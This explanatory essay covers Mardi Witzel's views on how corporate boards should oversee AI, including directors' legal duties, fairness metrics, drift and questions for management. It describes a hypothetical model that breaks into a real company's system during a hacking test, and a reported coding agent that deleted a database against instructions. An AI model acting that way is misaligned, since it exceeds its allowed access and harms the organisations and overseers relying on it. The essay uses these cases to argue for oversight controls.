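# Mardi Witzel on how corporate boards should oversee AI

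## Who Mardi Witzel is and why she puts AI before the board

Mardi Witzel is a Canadian technology executive who writes about how companies should govern their use of AI. She is chief executive of PolyML, a young machine-learning company. Her central claim is that a company's directors must answer for what it does with AI, however much of the work they leave to technical staff. She made this case most fully in *AI-Related Risk* (2023), a paper she wrote with Niraj Bhargava, who heads the AI governance firm NuEnergy.ai, for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario.

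A board of directors is legally responsible for managing a company or supervising those who manage it. In large companies, directors mostly supervise. They meet a few times a year, appoint the chief executive, approve the strategy and check that someone is managing the main risks. The chief executive and other executives, known as management, run the company day to day and report to the board. For example, if a lender wanted software to score loan applications, its directors would let management choose the product. The directors would find out which executive was responsible for the scores and how the company would learn that the scores had gone wrong.

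### How she came to the subject

Witzel came to AI late, through courses on governance. Early in her career she held divisional management roles in product management and marketing at NCR Corporation, according to PolyML's team page. In a 2024 interview on the podcast Voices of Leadership, she said she then stayed home to raise four children and did board work in the community. She said she had known nothing about AI until about four years before the interview. As her youngest child neared the end of school, she took a course on board oversight of ESG factors (the environmental, social and governance matters that ordinary accounts tend to miss), then the Institute of Corporate Directors' designation programme. In the institute's booklet she noticed a half-day class on AI governance. She became interested because its teachers described AI risk much as her ESG teachers had described environmental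 and social risk, as something that builds or destroys a company's value over years.

She read on her own for about eight months, starting with the European Union's proposed Artificial Intelligence Act, and a friend trained in EU law helped her through its 130 pages. She turned that reading into a white paper that she calls "sort of a primer for boards". Questions she had while writing it led her to PolyML, where the chief scientist, Gaston Gonnet, a co-founder of the software company OpenText, spent months teaching her about AI risk. She also asked Jim Balsillie, CIGI's founder, for advice, which led to her writing regularly for the think tank. She worked for a couple of years at NuEnergy.ai, where, according to PolyML, she was a vice president.

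By 2024 she sat on two advisory panels. One was a working group that gave Ontario's government ideas for the rules on its own use of AI; PolyML now lists that role as past. The other was the AI ethics panel of the Digital Governance Council, which works with private companies. She is also a public representative on the council of Ontario's professional body for accountants.

Witzel had expected this training to lead to more board seats. She told the podcast that she applied for a couple and was among the last few candidates, but did not get them. Her two decades of board experience are in not-for-profit organisations, and she says she has never written code and works "at a largely conceptual level". She is an informed advocate with a good view of both engineers and directors, but is less able to say from experience how the board of a large listed company behaves when an AI project goes wrong.

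She also has a commercial interest in AI governance. NuEnergy.ai offers AI management software and governance consulting, according to Communitech's *NuEnergy.ai pilots trust platform with RCMP*, and it advertised reviews of private companies' AI rules in a press release, *NuEnergy.ai announces Independent Review Service of AI Codes of Conduct*. PolyML sells machine-learning models that it describes as "interpretable and highly accurate". The firms are also linked through Gonnet, who is a co-inventor, with Bhargava and others, on the patent that NuEnergy.ai announced in *NuEnergy.ai secures patent for its Machine Trust Index*. Witzel is open about the connection between her policy work and her business. She said in the interview that PolyML's clients and prospects value this connection because she can tell them what regulators are saying and why interpretable AI matters.

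The 2023 paper suggests that companies might have to report how they monitor their models and how well they can explain them. If they did, both firms would probably gain customers, so the same conclusion would be more convincing from people with no financial interest in it. Few people in this field fit that description. Solway and Flynn (2026), in *Stop Hallucinating*, write that boards treating AI as an IT issue "are already behind", but they write for Bennett Jones, a Canadian law firm that also sells advice.

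### Governance, explainability and drift

AI governance means the policies, roles, checks and measurements by which an organisation keeps its use of AI safe, lawful and ethical. Witzel emphasises measurement. She uses "guardrail" to mean a quantity that the company has defined in measurable terms and that somebody measures. For example, a lender's promise to be fair becomes a guardrail when an employee compares approval rates across groups of applicants every month and has to report any gap. Witzel, Ian Robertson and Charles Radclyffe also criticise reliance on promises in *Navigating the AI Revolution* (2024), which they wrote for Kingsdale Advisors, a firm that advises companies on dealing with their shareholders. They call published AI principles "of zero value to stakeholders", since principles alone do not tell anyone what to do.

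Explainability is the degree to which people can tell how a model turns its inputs into its outputs. Witzel usually contrasts a Netflix film recommendation, which hardly anyone needs explained, with a prediction that a person will default on a loan, which the applicant and the bank both have reason to want explained. Neural networks, which pass data through many layers of learned numerical weights, are often accurate but very hard to explain. She calls explainability a fundamental requirement for judging a model on many other measures, including fairness. That seems too strong, because Bhargava's own company tests models it cannot see inside. He told VentureBeat, in *NuEnergy.ai secures a patent on its framework for responsible AI governance*, that the company generates test data and measures what comes out. An outsider can find that a closed model treats two groups differently without knowing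 why. Knowing why matters more when the company has to repair the model or defend a decision to the person it affected.

Model drift is the change in a model's performance after deployment as the data it receives diverges from its training data. Witzel gives the example of a model trained on summer temperatures that then has to make predictions in winter. She and Bhargava treat drift as normal and say companies should expect and manage it, sometimes by retraining the model on a regular schedule.

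### The argument of the 2023 paper

Banks used statistical models to set prices and catch fraud long before the current interest in AI, so Witzel and Bhargava had to explain what machine learning adds. In machine learning, a program finds its own rule from examples, which lets a company make predictions from far more data than older methods could handle. In the CIGI paper, they trace the technical risks to the data, the model and the period after deployment.

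Data becomes riskier because a company has to share it widely to get value from it. More departments gain access, which strains security and privacy. The data may also pass through partners and countries with different laws and ethical standards.

Developers can also misapply an algorithm when building a model and find patterns that don't exist, and more powerful models are harder to explain. How a model learns matters too. In supervised learning, developers supply examples with known answers, such as past loans marked repaid or defaulted. In unsupervised learning, the algorithm sorts through data without such answers, so the people overseeing it have nothing obvious to check the results against.

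Drift becomes a risk once a model is deployed. Witzel and Bhargava conflate different kinds of change when they call machine-learning models "dynamic and non-deterministic". Many models in business use do not change at all while they are in service. An ordinary credit model gives the same application the same score in June as in January, even though the applicants have changed. Chatbots do vary their answers, mostly because the software picks words partly at random. A model's behaviour can also shift overnight because the company has retrained it or a vendor has swapped in a new version. Watching the incoming data will catch drift between summer and winter but not a vendor's update, so somebody has to test the new version before the company relies on it.

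Witzel and Bhargava next turn to the organisation using AI and name four factors that enlarge the risk. The most familiar is speed and scale, since a biased model can screen every applicant while a biased recruiter sees only a few hundred. Another is what they call AI as empowering. "AI is not a passive technology", they write, because using it in a company's operations will affect customers, employees or the company itself, and because output that looks like evidence encourages managers to automate more decisions. They also return to the life cycle, because the organisation needs people and procedures for a product that still requires attention years after launch. The last factor is ethics. Stakeholders expect AI to be fair, accurate, secure, private and explainable all at once, and those demands fall on employees well outside the technical department.

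Witzel and Bhargava conclude from this that the potential for "really bad things to happen" has more to do with management and oversight than with "any mystical capacity of the technology itself". This is the most important sentence in the paper for directors. Witzel and Bhargava base it on reasoning about how the systems work and do not count past failures by cause, so a reader who doubts the proportion has no figures to check.

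A failure of management doesn't automatically concern the board, since companies mismanage many things that directors never hear about. The 2023 paper argues that AI does concern the board, partly because of how it is spread through a company. Leaders at the top set the company's ambitions for AI, but business units apply it to their own problems, so a manufacturer may use one model to steer robots and another to screen résumés, under managers who rarely speak to each other. The consequences can be legal, regulatory, reputational or financial, and they affect the whole company.

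The following year, Witzel and her co-authors at Kingsdale Advisors warned more bluntly that many companies already have AI running without the knowledge of directors or even senior executives, and that directors cannot "leave this to management". They also give a tactical reason for boards to act, which is that shareholders and regulators took the lead when boards held back on climate change, cybersecurity and diversity. They saw shareholders beginning to press companies such as Walt Disney and Apple about AI in the 2024 season of annual meetings. The warning about unknown AI is the better reason, but it supports a fairly modest job for the board, because directors can insist that management list all the AI in use, though how much the law lets them delegate is a separate matter.

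### Can the technology escape human control?

The case for blaming management depends on the premise that people can control current AI. Witzel and Bhargava wrote in 2023 that there was nothing super-human about it that "should enable it to escape human control and direction". They meant artificial narrow intelligence, systems that perform particular tasks without a human's general understanding, and they included ChatGPT, which they described as a sort of "smart digital librarian". They granted that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, was "trickier" because of the quantity of data behind it, but thought developers could in theory control what data went in and remove the undesirable parts.

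That assurance covers what goes into a model, and it was easier to accept when models produced text for a person to read. Solway and Flynn say the models of 2026 can deploy code and interact with a company's systems.

Witzel had loosened her position well before then. In the 2024 Kingsdale article, she and two co-authors write that AI systems "operate on their own" once people have built them and "essentially take over". On Voices of Leadership the same year, she discussed the dispute between Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google over his fears about the technology, and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, who rejects the idea that AI threatens human existence. She declined to pick a side, saying it was "really hard for somebody like me to comment" when leading scientists were so far apart. But she also asked why anyone who saw the possibility of such a threat would not try to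 address it. That reasoning gives a board a better starting point than the 2023 premise, because directors can prepare for a loss of control without first deciding how likely it is.

A hypothetical case challenges the 2023 premise further. An AI developer tests a model's hacking skills on a mock company network and tells the model that everything it encounters is simulated. But the test machine is connected to the internet by mistake. The model finds a system that shows signs of belonging to a real company and breaks in anyway.

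The faulty set-up is the kind of cause Witzel and Bhargava would expect. People made the error, and nobody corrected it before the model started running. Checking whether a test machine can reach the internet is a routine control.

A careful human tester who saw signs of a live company on the other end would have stopped and called someone. The break-in therefore needed both a bad network setting and a model that carried on despite those signs, and only the setting looks like an ordinary management failure. Such an episode would not be a full escape, because the model is working on a task that people gave it. The "direction" part of the 2023 phrase is what no longer holds, because the model attacks a system that nobody meant it to attack.

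Witzel and Bhargava could reply that recklessness comes from training, which a developer manages. This is fair for the developer, the organisation that builds the system, but it stretches "management" to cover nearly any harm an AI system could do. It also gives little help to a deployer, the organisation that uses a system somebody else built, because a deployer usually cannot train the recklessness out of a model it rents. The deployer can choose another supplier, restrict what the model can reach, keep records of what it does and make sure a person can stop it. None of these measures depends on the model believing what its users tell it.

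It is uncertain how far this applies to ordinary business. An invented case cannot show how often a model would behave like this, and a hacking exercise is very different from most corporate uses of AI. PolyML's first product analyses sensor data from welding robots to find out why they throw sparks, and a factory can reasonably keep treating it as a tool. A company that gives an AI agent the passwords to its own systems is closer to the imagined developer's position, and its directors would need to ask what the agent can access as well as how accurate it is.

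## Who answers for AI: directors' duties and the limits of delegation

Directors can delegate nearly all the work of governing AI, but they remain responsible under company law for supervising the people who do it. Witzel writes mostly about who in a company needs to know what. The legal duties come from statutes and courts, and it is mainly lawyers who have applied them to AI.

### How a board divides the work

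In the traditional view, as summarized by the Hoover Institution, directors may rely on management's information unless they see red flags. *What the Minutes Show*, a July 2026 column in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw, applies the same division between board and management to AI. Its author warns that a board trying to supervise every new tool would exhaust itself for nothing. Directors should instead work out when a use of AI goes from a convenience to a material risk, and expect proper reports on anything beyond that point.

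The lender that scores loan applications with AI might split the work like this (the example is invented, and a small company may have no committee):

| Who | What they do |
|---|---|
| Full board | Decides how much risk the lender will accept, confirms which executive answers for the scores, and sets which problems must reach directors |
| Risk or audit committee | Studies the results in detail, questions the executive and tells the board what has changed |
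| Management | Approves the use case, writes the policy, provides staff and money, and switches the system off if necessary |
| Technical staff | Choose the algorithm, test it, watch for drift and report the results, including bad ones |

Which committee oversees AI matters less than making the assignment explicit. In a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, three partners at the US law firm Debevoise & Plimpton suggest that companies consider an existing committee, such as audit or risk, or a dedicated technology committee (Gesser, Juergens and Regner, 2026, *Board Oversight of AI*).

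Below the board, responsibility tends to get lost between departments. The Slaw columnist describes IT, legal, procurement and privacy teams that each examine the part of a new tool closest to their own work and assume someone else is checking the rest. Solway and Flynn imagine a company where the chief operating officer sponsors a customer-service system, the chief information officer approves a separate productivity tool and business units launch their own chatbots. When a customer complains, no executive can say which models are in use or who can shut them down.

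Both pieces recommend that the board make management name an owner. In the CIGI paper, Witzel and Bhargava similarly suggest that companies disclose how the top body responsible for AI passes accountability down to each use case. A board can easily check that an owner exists, but it should also check that the owner has the authority to stop a project that another executive wants.

### What managers must know, and who translates

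Witzel and Bhargava say managers need to know what type of AI the company uses and for what purposes, what risk each application carries and how the company is handling that risk. They do not expect managers to understand the technical details. A manager at the lender could therefore meet the standard without being able to explain how a neural network learns, but would fail it if they did not know that the vendor had added an AI feature to the loan software.

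On Voices of Leadership, Witzel described a new kind of job, the "translator", for someone who understands the technology well enough to talk to data scientists and can then tell a business unit how it would benefit and what could go wrong. She thinks translators are needed because the people with the budget often cannot follow technical language, and the people building the models do not run the business. She does some of this work herself and expects the gap between the two groups to narrow over time.

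Witzel did not discuss a weakness in the translator's role. The translator works between engineers and business units, so directors will usually hear the translation only after an executive has summarised it. If the translator also works for the unit that wants the product, directors may hear more clearly about its benefits than its risks. They can guard against this by occasionally hearing from the engineers directly, even if they need help understanding the answers.

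Translation is especially important when engineers report a single accuracy figure. Witzel and Bhargava say companies should measure accuracy alongside fairness, bias and explainability, and an invented example shows why. Suppose the lender tests a model on 1,000 past borrowers, 800 from one group and 200 from another. The model is right about 95% of the larger group and 80% of the smaller one, so its overall accuracy is 92%. The engineers then produce a version that is right about 92% of the larger group and 88% of the smaller. Overall accuracy, the usual measure, falls slightly to 91.2%, but the gap between the groups shrinks from 15 percentage points to 4.

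The engineers can calculate both results, but choosing between them means deciding who should bear the mistakes, and that decision belongs to management within limits the board has set. Accuracy is also no measure of privacy, since a model may predict well because it uses data that customers never agreed to share. Witzel told the podcast that governance principles commonly call for accountable people whom anyone affected by an AI system can approach for redress. Even if errors are rare, a borrower whom the model wrongly rejects needs an employee with the power to reverse the decision.

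### The two duties in Canadian law

The Canada Business Corporations Act, which covers federally incorporated companies, gives each director two duties. The fiduciary duty is to act honestly and in good faith in the company's best interests. The duty of care is to use the care, diligence and skill of a reasonably prudent person in comparable circumstances. The Supreme Court of Canada treated the two duties as distinct in *Peoples Department Stores v. Wise* (2004).

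A director who pushes through a contract with an AI vendor because they secretly own shares in the vendor breaches their fiduciary duty. A director with no such interest who approves the same contract without asking whether anyone has tested the product may breach the duty of care. Most failures to oversee AI would look more like the second case.

Under the business judgment rule, Canadian courts generally defer to a reasonable decision that directors made honestly and on an informed basis, even if it turns out to be wrong. Lawson Lundell's *Can a Board of Directors Breach their Duties by Ignoring AI?* answers "increasingly yes". The firm's litigators, who defend directors for a living, reason that the standard of a prudent director changes over time and that the rule does not protect uninformed decisions. This is a sensible reading, but it is still a prediction, because they cite no judgment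 against a board for ignoring AI.

Courts look mainly at how directors reached a decision, so the board's records matter. If the lender's directors asked for test results, discussed them and approved a model that later failed, their minutes would help them defend the decision. Directors who had never raised the subject would have much less evidence to offer.

In the 2023 paper, Witzel and Bhargava argue instead from financial materiality, the test of whether omitting or misstating information could reasonably be expected to influence investors' decisions. Materiality concerns what a company should tell investors, while the statutory duties concern how directors behave. Whether a risk is material therefore doesn't determine whether directors have handled it carefully.

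Some of Witzel's later work comes closer to the language of duty, though it doesn't offer a legal theory of directors' duties. *Explainable AI Policy* (Witzel, Gonnet and Snider, 2024) lists clear roles and accountability for AI's outcomes among the best governance practices, but its advice is for policy makers. The Kingsdale article's warning that directors cannot leave AI to management is stronger, but its reasons are practical.

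### When directors can rely on experts

Canadian directors have a defence if they relied in good faith on a report from "a person whose profession lends credibility" to it, according to *AI in the Boardroom*, a June 2026 bulletin from the Canadian law firm Fasken. A report from a company's own data team probably wouldn't qualify.

The best guide is *Wise*, in which the directors of a retail group adopted a purchasing plan recommended by their vice-president of finance, and the business later went bankrupt. The vice-president had a commerce degree and 15 years of experience, but the Supreme Court held that this was not enough for the defence. He belonged to no regulated profession, and the court noted that the statute refers to a person's profession, not their position. Data scientists generally have no licensing body either. A licensed engineer on the team would have a better claim to count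 as a professional, and Fasken says hiring qualified outside advisers may strengthen the directors' case.

The directors in *Wise* still won because the court found that the plan was a reasonable response to a real business problem. A data team's report can similarly help directors because it is evidence that they informed themselves, even if it does not bring them within the statutory defence.

The answer is different in Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies. Gesser and colleagues explain that the state's statute makes directors "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on officers, employees or carefully selected experts, on matters the directors reasonably believe are within those people's competence. Directors who relied on the same data team's report would therefore probably be protected. But that protection doesn't make the report more reliable, and a team assessing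 its own model has an obvious reason to be generous, so for a high-stakes system the board should want someone else to test it too.

Directors may also be tempted to delegate their own reading to AI. Wilson (2025), in *Assistant or Authority?*, notes that the Canadian statute does not specifically restrict directors' use of AI, though it requires every director to be an individual. Fasken reports a March 2026 Australian judgment, *ASIC v Bekier*, in which some directors of a casino company had argued that they could not absorb all their board papers. The court accepted that AI could help with the papers but cautioned against substituting its summaries for careful reading. AI was not central to the case, and an Australian ruling does not bind Canadian courts. Still, directors' use of AI is probably common. Fasken cites a Nasdaq study in which 8% of directors and executives said their board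 used an approved AI tool, while "by some accounts" about two-thirds of board members use AI in their roles.

### Delaware's Caremark test

Shareholders who think a Delaware board ignored a serious risk can sue under the *Caremark* doctrine, named after a 1996 case. They must show either that the directors utterly failed to set up any system of reporting or controls, or that they had one and consciously failed to monitor it. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) quotes the original standard, under which "only a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight" is enough.

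The test is hard to meet because it requires bad faith. Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, so directors often pay nothing for ordinary negligence. Companies cannot excuse disloyalty, which under *Caremark* includes a conscious failure of oversight. Directors who received poor reports on AI and asked weak questions about them would usually not be liable.

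Shareholders relied on this test when they sued Boeing's directors after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. They alleged that no board committee had direct responsibility for aircraft safety, that the board did not discuss it regularly and that management had no set procedure for bringing safety problems to directors. In 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the main claim. The case then settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, without a trial to decide whether the directors were liable.

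Few companies depend on AI as much as Boeing depended on safety. Fenwick's *AI in the Boardroom* says the duty to monitor AI applies particularly where AI is a "mission-critical risk". AI would be such a risk for a developer of self-driving cars, but probably not for a shoe manufacturer that uses it to screen résumés. Akin Gump thinks that even well-governed companies may lack the minimum reporting system because AI has spread so fast. This is plausible, but the remedy is simple, since a board that gets regular reports on AI and acts on bad news has already answered most of a *Caremark* claim.

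Canadian directors should not take too much comfort from the Delaware standard. The federal statute does not let a company waive the duty of care, so a claimant can allege negligence without proving bad faith. The business judgment rule is directors' main protection.

### What is left after Canada's AI bill

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the federal government introduced in 2022 as part of Bill C-27, would have made more specific demands of Canadian companies. They would have had to assess whether their AI systems were "high impact" and, if so, reduce the risks, monitor the systems and keep records. When Witzel discussed the bill in 2024, it was in committee and critics were complaining about a lack of public consultation. It died in January 2025, when prorogation ended the parliamentary session. *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* (2025) argues that a series of missed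 opportunities delayed the bill until it died, and that the bill's promises of shared prosperity mostly favoured the AI industry.

No single law took its place. Lawson Lundell, writing after Ottawa appointed an AI minister in 2025, describes a patchwork:

- a voluntary federal code for companies with advanced generative AI
- a guideline on model risk from the federal financial regulator, which now explicitly covers machine learning
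- a notice from securities regulators on how existing law applies to AI, including exaggerated claims about it

Quebec goes further in protecting individuals. Solway and Flynn note that businesses there must tell people when a fully automated system has made a decision about them and offer human review on request. Mondaq's *Responsible AI is not just a tech issue* says the new minister has hinted at federal legislation.

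Directors' general duties matter more in these conditions because courts have no AI statute to measure a board against. Lawson Lundell expects judges to use the codes and guidelines as evidence of what a prudent board would have known, even where they do not strictly apply. But for customers, the general duties are a poor substitute for the lost bill. Directors owe their fiduciary duty to the company, so an applicant rejected by a biased model would normally have to rely on human rights, privacy or consumer law.

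### What boards say they do

Surveys suggest that boards discuss AI more than they organise themselves to oversee it. In a 2025 survey, the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), a US body, asked public company boards, "Which of the following activities relating to AI oversight has your board performed?" The question received 211 responses, and respondents could choose every activity that applied, according to NACD's *Director Essentials*. The wording sets a low bar, because a board could count something it had done only once.

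Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (April 2026) reports NACD findings that 17% of boards had an AI education plan for directors and 6% had a dedicated AI committee. If those figures come from the same survey, the 6% is about 13 boards. Not having a dedicated committee is weak evidence of neglect, since many boards assign AI oversight to their audit or risk committee.

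EqualAI (2026) reports that 62% of directors give agenda time to full-board discussions of AI. This roughly fits a McKinsey survey, also cited in the Axios article, in which nearly one in three directors said AI was not on their board's agenda. In the same survey, 66% said their boards had "limited to no knowledge or experience" of AI. Axios gives no sample sizes or exact questions for these results. Rahul Bhardwaj also said on Be It Resolved, the podcast of Canada's Institute of Corporate Directors, that two-thirds of directors had little or no AI literacy, but he may have been repeating the McKinsey finding rather than citing separate Canadian evidence.

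### Does a board need an AI expert?

One response to these numbers is to recruit a specialist. Akin Gump suggests making AI experience a criterion for at least one director on the audit, risk or governance committee. Solway and Flynn want AI expertise on the board or available to it. Axios cites an MIT study in which companies with AI-literate directors beat their peers by 10.9 percentage points in return on equity, but this does not show that the directors caused the difference. Profitable technology companies may find it easier to attract such directors.

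Gesser and colleagues are sceptical of having a designated AI expert on the board. They argue that few people have both deep AI knowledge and the other qualities a public company director needs, and that very few companies depend on AI enough to require one. They also worry that the other directors may defer to the expert and stop learning. They are right about the shortage. MSCI, which rates companies for investors, used GPT-4 to assess 24,035 directors of listed companies as of March 2024 and estimated that 2.4% of them, fewer than 600 people, had direct AI expertise.

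Their last objection is that AI experts often have investments in AI companies or ties to vendors. This would apply to Witzel, because a bank that recruited her as a director would have to manage her interest in PolyML.

The two camps partly agree. Gesser and colleagues want every director to have basic AI literacy, and de Jong, Maciejko and colleagues (2026), in *Power Steering, Not a Brake*, likewise say that every director should know something about AI. Gesser and colleagues also say companies should still appoint a good candidate who happens to know AI. The camps disagree mainly about whether having one expert makes the other directors more or less attentive, and Gesser and colleagues offer no data on this. A company that builds AI, or would fail if its AI failed, has good reason to appoint an expert despite the risk that other directors become less attentive. Most others would do better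 to train the whole board and pay an independent specialist to examine the few systems that could do serious harm.

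## What directors should ask management

The questions in the appendix to Witzel and Bhargava's 2023 CIGI paper are meant as examples of what a company might disclose to investors, not as a script for board meetings. They are grouped under the four headings of a draft reporting standard: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. Some would sound odd in a boardroom. One is how the body that oversees AI describes "the role of management in all this". That body is often the board, so directors would be asking management to speak for them.

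The questions still make a good agenda if a board reorders them. Walker and Fallon Smith, in *AI buck stops with boards*, write that AI often gets too little attention because its complexity and pace make it "hard to know where to dig". A board should first ask where the company uses AI, since every later answer depends on it. The sequence below follows one of the paper's cases, a manufacturer that uses AI in its robots and to screen résumés. The sample answers are invented.

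### Where the company uses AI and who is accountable

A good answer to "Where do we use AI?" is a written list that gives each system's purpose and supplier, the data it uses, the people it affects and the executive responsible for it. The manufacturer's list would include the résumé screener as well as the robots. "It's mostly on the plant floor" is an evasive answer because it omits the screener, which decides who gets an interview.

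Directors should also ask how management compiled the list. An email to department heads would miss an AI feature that a vendor had quietly added to the HR software, but a search of contracts and software accounts might find it. In an NACD survey cited in EqualAI's *AI Governance Playbook*, only 23% of boards had audited where their company used AI.

Next, directors need to know whether the company built each system or bought it. Witzel and Bhargava separate developers from deployers in a table of sample questions. They list ten questions for developers, including what data the model was trained on and why, how people checked it, and how much energy the training used. The six for deployers are less useful to a board because they are about what reporting standards should require. One is whether people always have a right to know when a machine has made a decision about them.

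The manufacturer is a deployer, but its directors would learn more from the developer questions, which management can put to the vendor. Directors could ask what résumés the vendor trained the screener on, and whether a lawsuit against any customer has traced the problem to the product. A good answer includes the vendor's replies and notes anything it refused to say. An answer that the vendor is the market leader shows only that other companies bought the product.

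On accountability, Witzel and Bhargava ask what the oversight body's terms of reference are, how it ensures it has the right skills and how it works with whoever governs the company's data. For the screener, management should be able to name one executive and say what that person can decide alone. Having a responsible AI committee doesn't answer that question. *Is your AI a witness for the defense or prosecution*, from the Swiss business school IMD, describes leadership teams that approve principles and appoint ethics committees while daily practice remains much less reassuring than their slides suggest. A director can test a committee by asking which project it last changed or refused.

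### How management assesses and measures risk

Witzel and Bhargava suggest directors ask how a company identifies, ranks and monitors AI risks, and whether it does so for the whole company, for each use case or both. The manufacturer should do both, because a single company-wide rating of "medium" could cover a harmless scheduling tool and a screener that turns away hundreds of people. If management offers only a colour on a chart, directors can ask what would change the rating to red.

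The strategy questions about how AI might affect cash flow, access to finance and the company's capacity to adjust when something goes wrong also apply here. For the screener, a good answer would include who it could harm, what a discrimination claim might cost and how the company would hire without it.

Witzel and Bhargava also divide metrics by level. Company-wide metrics include the compliance record, staff quality and stakeholder feedback, while use-case metrics include performance, fairness, explainability and security. They suggest that a company could aggregate the use-case figures. That is risky for fairness, because the average across ten systems can look good even when one of them is unfair.

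Directors' best follow-up questions are how the company defined a metric, how it calculated the target and whether a third party validated it. If management reports that its résumé screener is "94% accurate", that may only mean that the software agrees with recruiters' past choices 94% of the time. If those recruiters were prejudiced, a model that copied them would score very well. A better answer would give the number of applicants in each group, the rate at which each group advances and a target that management set before it saw the results.

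### What happens when a model drifts

Witzel and Bhargava ask whether companies should report how they monitor drift and how often it occurs. A board can request the same information privately. Management should be able to say what it checks, how often, what result would make it act and who would act. In *AI Governance in the Boardroom* (2025), the UK's Institute of Directors (IoD) similarly asks whether a company has "thresholds and escalation pathways" for systems that drift or become unreliable.

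If management says "We haven't seen any drift" after a model has been in service for two years, it may just mean that nobody has looked. "The model keeps learning" shouldn't reassure directors either, because a model that really does keep changing needs more frequent checks.

### A worked example: the résumé screener

Suppose the manufacturer's screener handled 2,400 applications last year (all the numbers are invented). Of 1,400 applicants in one group, 420 (30%) advanced to an interview. Of 1,000 in another group, 210 (21%) advanced. The ratio of the second group's rate to the first's is 0.70.

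US federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. To reach 0.80, the screener would have had to advance 240 people from the second group, 30 more than it did.

With this many applicants, luck is unlikely to explain the gap of nine percentage points, which is about five times its standard error. In a small hiring round where 3 of 10 applicants advanced from one group and 2 of 10 from the other, the ratio would be even lower, at 0.67, but one person's result could account for it.

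The ratio does not prove that the screener treated similar applicants differently. The two groups may have applied for different jobs, so the board should first ask for the same figures by job. They might look like this:

| | First group advanced | Second group advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Plant jobs | 336 of 840 (40%) | 96 of 240 (40%) |
| Office jobs | 84 of 560 (15%) | 114 of 760 (15%) |
| All jobs | 420 of 1,400 (30%) | 210 of 1,000 (21%) |

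In this version, the groups advance at the same rate within each kind of job. The overall gap appears because most of the second group applied for office jobs, where fewer applicants advance. The board would then ask about recruitment, specifically why so few people in that group apply to the plant.

If the gap persists within each job, the board has more to ask about the screener:

- What has management found out about the cause?
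- Who chose the cut-off score, and would a different one narrow the gap?
- How did the two groups fare when recruiters read the résumés themselves?
- What evidence shows that a high score predicts good work?

The last question is hard to answer well because the company can see how its hires perform but will never know how most of the 1,770 rejected applicants would have done.

Directors should see both groups' rates as well as the ratio, because the ratio can rise above 0.80 even if no one in the second group is better off. For example, if the first group's rate fell to 25% and the second group's stayed at 21%, the ratio would rise to 0.84.

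Drift could produce the original gap even if nobody changes the model. Suppose 27% of the second group advanced when the screener was new, for a ratio of 0.90. Then a new training college opens, and many of its graduates belong to that group. The screener was not trained on the college's certificates and scores them low, so the group's rate falls to 21%. A fairness test at launch would have missed this, and an annual test might find it only after a year of wrong rejections. Quarterly checks would be safer, with an extra one whenever the vendor changes the software.

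The four-fifths benchmark is losing official support in the US. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the guidelines' approach to unintentional discrimination was unconstitutional. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The law firm DLA Piper, in *US federal*, still advises employers to keep monitoring for such gaps.

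The manufacturer's board should want the monitoring anyway, and a Canadian company can use 0.80 as an alarm level even though US guidelines don't govern its hiring in Canada. The bigger practical danger is losing the data needed to calculate the ratio. ASE's *What's New at the EEOC* reports that the agency also wants to drop the rules that make employers keep records for assessing the impact of their selection methods.

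### Do directors need an explainable model to judge fairness?

Witzel called explainability a fundamental requirement, but also said on Voices of Leadership that people are "in a better position" to judge fairness if they can see how the system works. The résumé example supports only the second, milder claim.

The manufacturer found the gap by counting how many applicants from each group advanced. It needed data on each applicant's group and outcome, but it didn't need to explain how the system made its decisions. The result would have been the same 0.70 whether a simple formula or a neural network had selected those applicants.

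Finding the cause is harder, though the company can learn something by testing the model from outside. Staff could take 200 real résumés, add a two-year career break to a copy of each and run both versions through the screener. If the copies consistently scored lower, staff would know that the model penalises career breaks. But this method only tests the details staff think of, and the model might respond to a combination they missed. Asking a chatbot why it rejected someone is even less reliable, because it can write a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the score.

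With a fully interpretable model, staff could see the penalty for career breaks directly, along with other penalties they hadn't suspected. This is a real advantage, even if Witzel's company has a commercial reason to stress it.

Even full transparency in the model still wouldn't show whether the penalty was fair. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, warns that AI screeners can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer cannot adequately explain. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, says the test for any screening device under US civil rights law is whether it measures what the job requires. To apply that test, the manufacturer would need evidence about welders, such as whether those who took career breaks do worse work.

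Directors should therefore reject the false claim that a black-box system can't be tested for bias. They should also reject the inference that a system is fair because it is fully explainable. If a system affects people's livelihoods, a board could reasonably also insist on a vendor that will help find the cause of any gap in outcomes between groups.

### What the 2023 questions lack now

Newer lists are longer and cover more ways AI can go wrong. The IoD has 12 principles, each with its own questions for boards, and Solway and Flynn describe 30 issues. Witzel and Bhargava are still more rigorous about how a company defines and validates its metrics. But they wrote when most business AI made predictions or produced text, and a board that used only their questions would now miss at least four subjects.

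**Agents that act on company systems.** An AI agent plans and carries out tasks through other software with little human input. The manufacturer's screener only scores résumés, but an agent might also send rejections, book interviews and edit personnel records. Solway and Flynn cite a July 2025 case in which the founder of SaaStr reported that a coding agent had deleted a database during a change freeze, despite instructions not to touch anything. The IoD mentions agents only briefly, so Solway and Flynn are the better guide to them.

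Directors should ask what each agent can change without a person's approval and whether the company can undo those changes. A good answer describes the agent's permissions, for example that it can read personnel records but has no means of altering them. It isn't enough for management to say it has told the agent not to make a change, as the deleted database shows.

**Staff use of unapproved tools.** Witzel and her Kingsdale co-authors warned in 2024 about AI that directors didn't know existed, but the 2023 questions don't cover employees using chatbots on their own. The IoD calls this "common practice". Solway and Flynn give the example of Samsung, which restricted such tools after staff pasted source code and internal meeting notes into ChatGPT.

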